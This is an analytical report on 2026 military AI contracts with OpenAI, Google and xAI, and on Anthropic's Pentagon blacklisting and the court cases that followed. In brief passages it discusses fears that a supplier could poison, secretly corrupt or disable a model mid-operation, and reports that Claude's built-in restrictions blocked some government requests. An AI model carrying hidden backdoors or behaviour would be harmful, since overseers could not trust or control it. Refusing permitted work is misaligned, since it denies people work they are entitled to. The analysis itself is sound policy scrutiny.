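This dependence strengthened Michael's other argument, that a weapon or planning tool must not fail during a battle. On 3 March he described a "holy cow" moment on reading the contracts for commands that run air operations over Iran, China and South America. According to Stone's Reuters report, he found dozens of restrictions, including one against planning an operation that might lead to explosions. If an operator broke the terms, Michael said, the model could in theory "just stop in the middle of an operation". According to Fortune (2026), he also worried that a rogue developer might "poison the model" to make it useless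 to the military. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit the use of its technology ad hoc.

Commanders don't want a tool that its maker can switch off, which is the danger Michael described. A classifier, the model's training or an administrator who closes an account can stop the tool from working, but contract language alone can't. An "any lawful use" clause therefore removes the danger only if it also governs the safety stack, and OpenAI insists that its clause does not.

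### What OpenAI signed

On 23 February, the Pentagon was speeding up its outreach to OpenAI, but a source told Axios that the two sides were "not close to getting a deal" (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026). They reached one four days later, and OpenAI announced it within hours of Hegseth's designation of Anthropic, which had refused to drop two restrictions.

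OpenAI named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The contract protects each of them by referring to existing rules. OpenAI's system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, or make other high-stakes decisions where those rules require human approval. When the Pentagon handles private information for intelligence work, it must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and with other authorities, including the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence gathering. The text OpenAI published also rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities".

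In the February text, then, the Pentagon mostly promised OpenAI to follow rules that already bound it. Breaking that promise would give OpenAI grounds to terminate the contract that it might not otherwise have. But the promise doesn't forbid any use that the law and Pentagon policy allow.

That helps to explain why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's limits just after punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits that sounded the same, a puzzle raised by Laperruque (2026) in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*. Tillipman thinks the difference lies in who interprets the limits. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI accepted limits defined by legal authorities that the government interprets. She argues that the Pentagon could sign because the structure of OpenAI's agreement removed the risk of a supplier disabling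 the model during an operation.

OpenAI puts more weight on three protections outside these clauses. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates the safety stack, and engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the government. OpenAI argues that these protections make its red lines easier to enforce than those in Anthropic's original contract.

### The backlash and the amendment

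The announcement went badly. Users organised a boycott that helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store, and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered questions on X and went back to Michael to renegotiate. On 2 March he told staff that OpenAI should not have rushed to announce the deal on a Friday. He wrote that the company had been trying to calm the dispute, but "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy", as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

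Critics had focused on a gap in the February text. It restricted monitoring of "private information", which arguably excludes location records, browsing histories and financial data that anyone can buy from a broker. According to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, before the amendment OpenAI's Boaz Barak could not point to a clause that barred analyzing such data in bulk, but said both sides understood the contract to prohibit it.

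The new language bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted that this rules out deliberately tracking, surveilling or monitoring Americans, including by buying or using commercially acquired personal data. It also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

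Public pressure had changed a military contract in three days, much faster than OpenAI or Google usually responds to critics. The Pentagon may have conceded little. One of its officials told Axios that the added words proved the quarrel with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Neither side had formally signed the new language at that point.

### What Google and xAI agreed to

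Google's full contract is classified, and its terms are known mainly through The Information, which first reported the deal. Under the terms quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, Google's system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the US or for autonomous weapons, which here include software that selects targets. The sentence ends with a qualification, "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". It must also adjust its safety settings when the government asks, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

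Google's sentence on weapons covers more than OpenAI's in one respect, because it names target selection and applies whether or not another rule requires human control. But its wording is much weaker. It uses "should not", which reads more like advice, while contract lawyers normally write "shall not" or "will not" to create a duty, as OpenAI's did. Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who campaigned against the deal, called it "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The sentence is also ambiguous about surveillance. If the phrase about human oversight applies to surveillance as well as weapons, Google has accepted mass surveillance of Americans as long as an appropriate person supervises it.

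Even less is known about xAI. A defence official confirmed to Axios in February that the company had agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems under the "all lawful use" standard. xAI did not respond to reporters' questions. Altman told his staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". This was a rival's guess, though no public information contradicts it.

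| Term | OpenAI | Google, as reported | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful use |
| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | Nothing public |
| Autonomous weapons | May not independently direct them where law or policy requires human control | "Should not" be used for them, or to select targets, without appropriate human oversight | Nothing public |
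| Control of the safety stack | OpenAI, by its own account | Google adjusts it at the government's request | Nothing public |
| Basis for these terms | Excerpts from OpenAI and redacted contract papers | Press reports and one official's confirmation | One official's confirmation |

Bargaining power may explain part of the difference between OpenAI and Google. OpenAI negotiated the week the Pentagon was losing its only model for classified work. By late April the Pentagon had agreements with OpenAI and xAI, so it needed Google less. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have agreed to similar terms, according to Fortune (2026).

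### Buying Americans' location data

Many phone apps record where their users go, and brokers sell the records. Suppose a military command buys a year's worth of these records and asks a model to find everyone who regularly visits certain places.

Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that government agencies may lawfully buy such data, but the law is not fully settled. In 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for some electronic location tracking, and Laperruque notes that the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking that purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment. No independent court has ruled on the purchases, so for now the government's own lawyers decide what is lawful.

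The cost of analysts used to limit what anyone could do with the records, because each analyst can follow only so many people. A model can go through all the records, combine them with other purchased data and, in Astral Codex Ten's example, give every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. The Pentagon evidently wanted the option to do some work of this general kind, since Michael complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people" with its model.

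As far as anyone knows, xAI's terms allow the request if the government considers it lawful. Google's contract discourages the request if it counts as mass surveillance, a term that no published text defines. OpenAI's February text might have allowed it on the grounds that purchased data isn't private.

OpenAI's amendment is an improvement. It forbids deliberately tracking Americans with commercially acquired data, so the command could not ask the model to follow a named American through purchased records. But the command will more often be looking for foreigners in a dataset that also contains Americans. Laperruque cites US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were American, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans, and the military could argue that it had not intentionally tracked any of them.

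The government has also long held that "surveillance" means collecting information, not searching what it already has. The amendment seems to address this by referring to the "use" of purchased data, but only if that use amounts to tracking, surveillance or monitoring. Laperruque found no general definition of "tracking" or "monitoring" in the laws the contract cites. He also asks whether an excluded agency such as the NSA could have another part of the Pentagon run a request for it. EFF, a digital rights group, doubts that any private arrangement can restrain surveillance agencies, because secret agreements and technical assurances have never been enough to do so.

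### Approving a target in seconds

In the second case, a model ranks possible targets, and an officer looks at each for a few seconds before approving it. The officer decides, at least formally.

As with the analyst's ranked list of forty sites, OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons probably doesn't apply, because a human made the decision. Directive 3000.09 sets no minimum time for an operator to consider the targets that software has prioritised. Google's sentence is more relevant because it mentions target selection. But someone would have to decide whether a few seconds of attention is "appropriate human oversight and control", and under either contract the government makes that judgment first.

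Israel's use of a system called Lavender shows how cursory such approval can become. Personnel spent less than a minute on each target the system generated, and one, quoted by Laperruque, described adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Axios reported that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds of human review. Even under that rule, an officer who spent five seconds on each target could approve a thousand in under an hour and a half.

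Fortune reported in March that AI was helping the US military identify potential targets "at a rapid pace" in the war on Iran. Speed alone doesn't show carelessness, since many officers may have shared the work and spent much longer on each target than the pace suggests. But a contract that requires only that a human approve each strike sets no standard for how carefully that person must review the target.

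Michael has a good answer for some cases. When a missile is 90 seconds away, or drones are approaching a base full of sleeping soldiers, waiting for careful human review may get people killed. A wrong decision to fire at an object in space is also unlikely to hurt anyone. Neither reason applies to a strike on a building that will still be there tomorrow. A contract could easily treat the two differently, with a fast track for defence against incoming weapons and a slower one for strikes on places where people live, but none of the published excerpts does so.

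OpenAI also argues that autonomous weapons need a model on the weapon itself, while its own models stay in the cloud. Astral Codex Ten objects that software in a data centre can steer a drone just as a distant human pilot does. Cloud deployment makes a model harder to use where an enemy jams the connection, but it doesn't prevent the model from being used to rank targets at headquarters.

### A new policy after the signature

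If the Pentagon reissues Directive 3000.09 next year and lets software choose certain targets without human judgment, which version would apply to OpenAI's contract, the new one or the old one?

OpenAI replies that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", and that its models must therefore stay within current standards even if the government later loosens them. Its head of national security partnerships said the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, pointed to date stamps in the text.

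The published excerpts support this only weakly. They date only one policy, Directive 3000.09 ("dtd 25 January 2023"), in a sentence that requires testing and verification. The years in some of the laws are part of their names. The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. If the date on the directive locks in anything, it is most clearly the duty to test weapons. A new policy could still shorten the list of cases in which a human must be in control.

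Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, is confident that the quoted language doesn't tie the contract to the law as it stood at signing. The lawyer Astral Codex Ten consulted agreed. In their view, a contract that names a law normally means the current version, unless it clearly provides otherwise. OpenAI could argue that courts tend to let specific terms prevail over general ones such as "all lawful purposes". But that helps only if the specific terms refer to the old rules.

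A definition of "applicable law" elsewhere in the contract could settle the matter in OpenAI's favour. The critics acknowledge that they have seen only excerpts, and when The Intercept (2026) asked for the wording in March, a spokesperson sent links to Altman's earlier statements. Publishing such a definition seems unlikely to reveal military secrets, so OpenAI's failure to do so counts somewhat against the company.

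The case is plausible because Hegseth's January memo ordered officials to bring existing AI policy into line with his strategy, and his new board may be able to waive non-statutory requirements such as Directive 3000.09.

If the parties disagreed about what the contract allowed, the government would act on its own reading first. Under an ordinary federal contract, Tillipman explains, a supplier usually has to keep working and seek a remedy later, normally money. The 2025 award to Anthropic was an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible contract outside the main procurement rules, and the other companies' prototype awards may well have taken the same form. Such agreements have no standard process for disputes, so OpenAI would have only the remedies it had negotiated. Even if OpenAI won quickly, the Pentagon would already have used the model in the way the company objected to.

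### When the safety stack blocks a lawful request

According to Astral Codex Ten, the safety stack was the only part of OpenAI's arrangement that might work, and it was odd that OpenAI did not present it as the main part or publish the clause that guarantees it.

Tillipman asks which provision prevails if the safety stack blocks something that the "all lawful purposes" clause permits. Hegseth's memo suggests that the Pentagon would expect the clause to prevail. At a staff meeting in March, Altman said he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the Pentagon to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". This makes OpenAI's control depend on staying ahead of its competitors. A company that fell behind, or badly needed the contract, would find it harder to keep a filter that the Pentagon disliked.

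The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model that would rarely refuse requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that contract papers released under a freedom of information lawsuit contained a request for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was an early draft and that it rejected the language, but it is unclear whether the signed contract included it. The lawsuit had sought only final contracts, and a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Both parties had also signed a separate paper on 6 February that appears to accept a contract amendment with the same number as the document.

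Google seems to have conceded the point by agreeing to adjust its filters on request. If so, its safety systems can still prevent accidents and misuse by individual staff, but they can't enforce a limit the Pentagon wants removed. By September, officials were describing early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

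A company may not be able to withdraw its model either. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready, even if Anthropic ordered the military to stop using it.

### What a supplier can see on a classified network

OpenAI says its cloud arrangement lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". To do that, it would need to see the requests or run classifiers on them, and have people with clearances review whatever the classifiers flag. A classifier might catch an order to fly a drone into a crowd, but it would be less likely to catch a table of coordinates or purchased data with the broker's name removed.

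OpenAI's cleared engineers could supply some of the context. An amended contract dated 27 February lets the company send them to combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). They would work closely with the military, but because their job is to help it use the system, they would be awkwardly placed to inspect that use. Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." An engineer who did see a red line crossed could not tell the public, or even a colleague without the right clearance.

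The government blacked out all of the same contract's "System Oversight" section, which may give OpenAI strong rights to inspect, or very few. The documents released so far on Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those on their classified deployments, which may include one. The Google employees who protested in April had argued that, on a classified network, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

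Anthropic's experience supports them. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command was using Claude in the campaign, including to identify targets. In June, Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the strike, and he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

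Tillipman notes that Claude ran on classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Palantir denies fault, as it has an obvious interest in doing. Outsiders can't easily check the denial because, as The Intercept observed, trade secrecy and national security hide much of the industry's part in such operations.

Amodei's answer is striking because few suppliers had more reason to find out. His company had gone to court over limits on the military's use of Claude, and more than three months had passed since the strike. Yet even if Anthropic had known everything about any role Claude played, it might not have found a breach. If Claude had put the school on a target list and an officer had approved it, the strike would not have crossed either of Anthropic's two red lines, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI's published terms wouldn't clearly forbid such a strike either.

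A supplier could ask for less than a veto, such as the right to have cleared staff examine the model's logs after a strike kills civilians. This would not interrupt an operation, so Michael's fear of a model stopping halfway through one would not apply. The company would learn whether its product had failed and whether it needed to fix the model or tighten its terms. No published excerpt of any of these contracts includes such a right.

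## What refusing the Pentagon cost Anthropic

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's staff AI service. The Pentagon told the company it had to drop every restriction on use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Because it kept those two, Anthropic lost almost all of its classified work for the Pentagon over the next year, along with some business unrelated to the military. Its total revenue still grew very quickly. But a judge blocked the government's harshest measures after four weeks, so they never had their full effect on the company.

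### The two restrictions and the deadline

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is the fullest account of the dispute and relies mainly on facts that neither side contested. By January 2026, the terms for Pentagon users already permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The two remaining limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

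From December to March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, who held the Pentagon's AI portfolio. Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. He also considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons. In his public statement, he wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on this problem, but the Pentagon had not accepted. In court, the company added that dropping the two limits would erode its founding purpose.

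Toropin and O'Brien (2026), in *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*, quoted the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as writing that the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. He said it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement either. But the Pentagon would not let any company dictate terms for its operations. Michael had already argued that suppliers lack the democratic authority to do so and that a military tool must not fail in battle. He also complained that, as he recalled, Anthropic's leaders told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line, which no officer would want to do during an attack.

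If the Pentagon wanted neither use, it would have given up little by ruling both out in the contract. Anthropic could instead have trusted the Pentagon to do as it said. Each side seems to have worried about what the other might do later. Anthropic said the last draft it received "made virtually no progress" on either use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would end its contract, designate it a supply-chain risk, and cut it off from other agencies and from anyone who worked with the military. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

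Amodei refused on 26 February. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. He promised to help the Pentagon move to another supplier and to keep Claude available in the meantime. Michael responded on X that Amodei had "a God-complex". Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, thought the Pentagon was being unprofessional. He said that when a company turns down business because it fears the consequences, officials should find out privately what problem it is trying to solve.

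### The president's order and the designations

At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies that needed time to replace it, like the Pentagon, were given six months. Trump also threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that period.

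A little over an hour later Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Read literally, this would have stopped Amazon, a military contractor, from renting Anthropic the servers that Claude runs on. Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no legal power to impose such a broad ban. Government lawyers later conceded this in court, though Hegseth never withdrew the order.

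Civilian agencies, none of which was going to use Claude to aim a weapon, complied within hours or days. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on a shared government platform, and the Treasury and the State Department dropped it. The director of the agency that regulates housing finance announced that it was doing the same. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission were told to "pull Claude off the website".

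The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo on the risk that Michael completed on Monday 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic had become a threat in stages. It had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an approval role in operations, and used the negotiations for public relations while growing "increasingly hostile" in the press. Finally, its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. He warned that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party" and that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a battle.

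The operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor, reportedly Palantir, about Claude's role in it. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before 27 February that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

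Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. One of the two laws requires all challenges to go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed its other claims in Lin's court in San Francisco.

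### What the executives expected to lose

Three Anthropic executives estimated the damage in sworn statements: Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer; Thiyagu Ramasamy, who ran sales to government; and Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried a Reuters summary of their figures. The figures cover overlapping categories, so they can't be added together.

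| Business at risk | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue |
| All work for the Pentagon | Hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue |
| The public sector as a whole | More than $500 million of expected annual recurring revenue could shrink or disappear if defence contractors cut ties |
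| Defence contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon | 50% to 100% of revenue from them |
| The whole company | "Multiple billions of dollars" of 2026 revenue |

Even the smallest of these estimates is larger than the annual value of the July 2025 award, so the award was a poor measure of what the Pentagon was worth to Anthropic. Much of the rest presumably came through Palantir and other contractors that had built Claude into their products.

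Rao had adjusted the largest estimate for the chance that a given customer would take a "maximal reading" of the government's actions and avoid Anthropic altogether. Smith said one partner had switched to a rival model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, which eliminated an expected $100 million of future sales. Talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million had run into trouble, and a $15 million contract was on hold. He also described $80 million of deals held up because customers wanted the right to cancel. A financial technology company halved a $10 million contract, citing the Pentagon dispute. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it.

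None of Smith's examples involved weapons. A bank can legally use Claude regardless of the Pentagon's view of it, but the bank's lawyers may still prefer another supplier because the president has threatened Anthropic with prosecution.

Anthropic made these forecasts while asking judges for emergency relief, and it had to convince them that it would suffer serious harm, so Rao had a reason to play up the danger. A few days earlier, Amodei was writing to customers and had a reason to play it down. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, dated 5 March, Amodei (2026) wrote that the designation left the "vast majority" of them unaffected because it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The two statements are compatible, since Amodei was describing the designation's legal reach and Rao was predicting how customers would behave.

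### What the accounts show

Anthropic's October S-1 and its amendment allow a rough check of the forecasts. Going by its reported revenue and growth rates, Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the forecast loss of "multiple billions" meant $3 billion, it would have been less than a tenth of that revenue. Revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation, and cash flow was positive in the first half of the year.

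The government argued that Anthropic's growth showed it had suffered no real stigma. Lin gave this argument little weight because her preliminary injunction of 26 March had suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and one of the two designations until she could decide the case. Rao's forecast had assumed that all of these would stay in force.

The second designation, however, stayed in force because the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend it. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges' interference in a war, according to a passage of the order quoted in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a page in Clearinghouse's database of lawsuits. The accounts therefore show that Anthropic could afford exclusion from Pentagon work, but not that it could have survived comfortably if every military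 contractor had stopped doing business with it.

Anthropic had earlier forecast losses from the designation. By September, it said the designation had already cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This is difficult to check because contracts that were never signed don't appear in the accounts. By the third quarter, Anthropic was also buying extra computing at short notice, which suggests that demand exceeded its capacity. A company short of capacity can often sell what a lost customer would have used to someone else, so a lost contract probably costs it less than the contract's face value.

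The S-1's warning about lost and delayed sales matches what Smith described in March. But it was one item in about 94 pages of risks, by Nolan's count, and it does not measure how often customers held back.

Some of the cost fell on other companies. Figma, which makes design software, had used Claude to build AI features for products it sells to federal agencies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reported that Figma told investors in May that the dispute could harm those sales. Trade associations told Lin that their members were losing contracts and might have to re-engineer products that included Claude's work. Such disruption to customers may hurt Anthropic for longer than any cancelled deal, because a software company that has had to explain its dependence on Claude to shareholders may build its next product to work with several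 models.

Anthropic's largest lasting loss is probably the defence business it had expected to build. Ramasamy said Anthropic's annualised public-sector revenue had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and that the company had projected several billion dollars of business over the next five years. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026), the Pentagon's technology chief said in September 2026 that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic and expected to move the rest by the end of the month. Once other suppliers' models are running in those systems, Anthropic may find it hard to return even if it wins every appeal.

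### What Anthropic gained

Anthropic's clearest gain was the consumers who downloaded Claude during the boycott of OpenAI. Many were probably using the free version, and some will have returned to OpenAI, so the rise in downloads is weak evidence of lasting revenue.

The refusal also won Anthropic an unusually broad set of allies. The briefs supporting it in Washington came from 149 former judges, former service secretaries and retired officers, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, Catholic theologians and the main technology trade groups. Staff at OpenAI and Google filed one too. The court accepted only one brief for the Pentagon, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. Many of Anthropic's supporters were defending free speech or limits on executive power more than its views on AI, but their support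 was still a strong endorsement for a company that sells trust to cautious businesses.

The refusal's effect on recruiting is harder to judge. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies signed a brief in Lin's court, but they were worried about their own freedom to debate the risks of AI, and supporting a rival in court doesn't mean they wanted to work there. The refusal may have done more to help Anthropic keep its staff. Google's contract two months later led to resignations, and Anthropic had recruited many people who cared about the same issues.

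Investors continued to fund Anthropic, through a funding round in May and a record share sale in November. They may have admired the refusal or simply wanted a share of a fast-growing business. Several of the investment groups that filed briefs on Anthropic's side, such as the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, have an ethical mission and are not typical of the market.

Parts of the government also kept working with Anthropic. In April the company announced a programme to use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cyber security, and Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. News reports cited in Lin's order indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos around that time. This suggests that a company with a good enough model can keep doing business with a customer that has officially declared it a danger.

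### Why the two courts disagreed

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against it on 25 September, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao.

| | Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, first passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
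| Must the supplier have bad intentions? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unconstitutional | Acceptable because of the urgency |
| Outcome | The government may not enforce the designation, the president's order or the ban on contractors | The exclusion stands |

Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the laws. Congress passed the older law because it feared that hostile states would hide malicious code in military equipment. Lin concluded that it covers covert attacks, not a supplier openly arguing about contract terms, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with that reading. But the newer law is broader. Katsas wrote that whether it applies depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and he had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions.

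Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the majority had also read the newer law too broadly. The law lists "manipulate" with other forbidden acts such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she took it to mean something similarly deceptive. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

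The courts also took different views of what Anthropic could do to a model in use. Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation. Anthropic answered that it could not reach, change or switch off a model running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before using it. The government offered no evidence against this in Lin's court. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. At a hearing in July, they said AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to inspect like hardware, according to the Associated Press' *Judge* (2026).

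The D.C. Circuit majority found the danger of future versions sufficient to uphold the supply chain risk label. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new Claude through training and that the military can't rely on models "trapped in amber". The majority also noted several occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin looked at one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

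The majority were right that the Pentagon will need new versions and that tests can miss hidden behaviour, but both are true of every supplier's models. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. By OpenAI's own description, its safety stack gives the company more technical power over a running model than Anthropic had. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI anyway, so its fear of Anthropic must have come from something other than the technology.

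The courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive even though Hegseth made both designations on the same day and relied on Michael's reasoning for both, so wording can't explain the disagreement. Lin pointed to Michael's complaints about the press and to Hegseth's post accusing the company of "arrogance". She also thought Michael's "very close" email made little sense if he believed Anthropic was equivalent to a hostile power. The majority replied, in effect, that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused the contract term.

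The dates don't show whether the government was retaliating for Anthropic's criticism, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the Pentagon in the same public statement. The scale of the response is better evidence. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so. The Pentagon's best argument for going further is that cancelling its own contracts would have left Claude inside its contractors' products, and the majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining each use. But Michael's memo didn't mention that problem, and the problem was no reason to order the housing-finance regulator to stop using Claude or to forbid military contractors from buying it for unrelated work. Retaliation explains those measures much better, although the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's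 supply chain.

The two courts also differed on notice. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, more than two weeks after the designation, and Hegseth rejected the company's response on 3 June. The majority concluded that an earlier chance to respond would have changed nothing. Lin thought it might have, because Anthropic could have quickly corrected the belief that it had a back door into the Pentagon's systems.

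Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed with Lin that officials should not be able to end a court case by invoking national security. But he objected that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers but a weaker one for calling Anthropic a security risk, particularly as the company had promised to keep Claude running during the transition.

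On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse thought it likely would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The exclusion remains in force until the court acts.

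### The price other companies saw

Anthropic kept both restrictions under about as much pressure as a government can put on a supplier without seizing it. It could afford to because little of its business was with the public sector and it had just closed a large funding round. Even so, it faced the full set of measures for four weeks before Lin suspended most of them, and it waited five more months for her final ruling. A small company that sold mainly to the Pentagon might have run out of money in that time, and its managers, knowing this when they received the ultimatum, would be much less likely to refuse.

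Anthropic's rivals could see the consequences of refusing without waiting for the courts. OpenAI reached its deal within hours of Hegseth's post, and Google signed while one of the two designations was still in force. Neither company's decision proves that it was afraid, since both had other reasons to want the work. But Anthropic had listed its disrupted deals in public court papers to show how badly the government had treated it, and any executive considering a refusal could now read that list to see what to expect.

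The September ruling upheld part of the penalty for Anthropic's refusal. If it stands, the Pentagon can exclude a company for refusing a contract term, even if the company acts openly and means no harm. Henderson warned that any company that replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking a designation. The ruling does not revive Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic, which would have cost Anthropic the most. But Lin noted that the Pentagon can choose its contractors and could quietly stop hiring those that ignored the ban.

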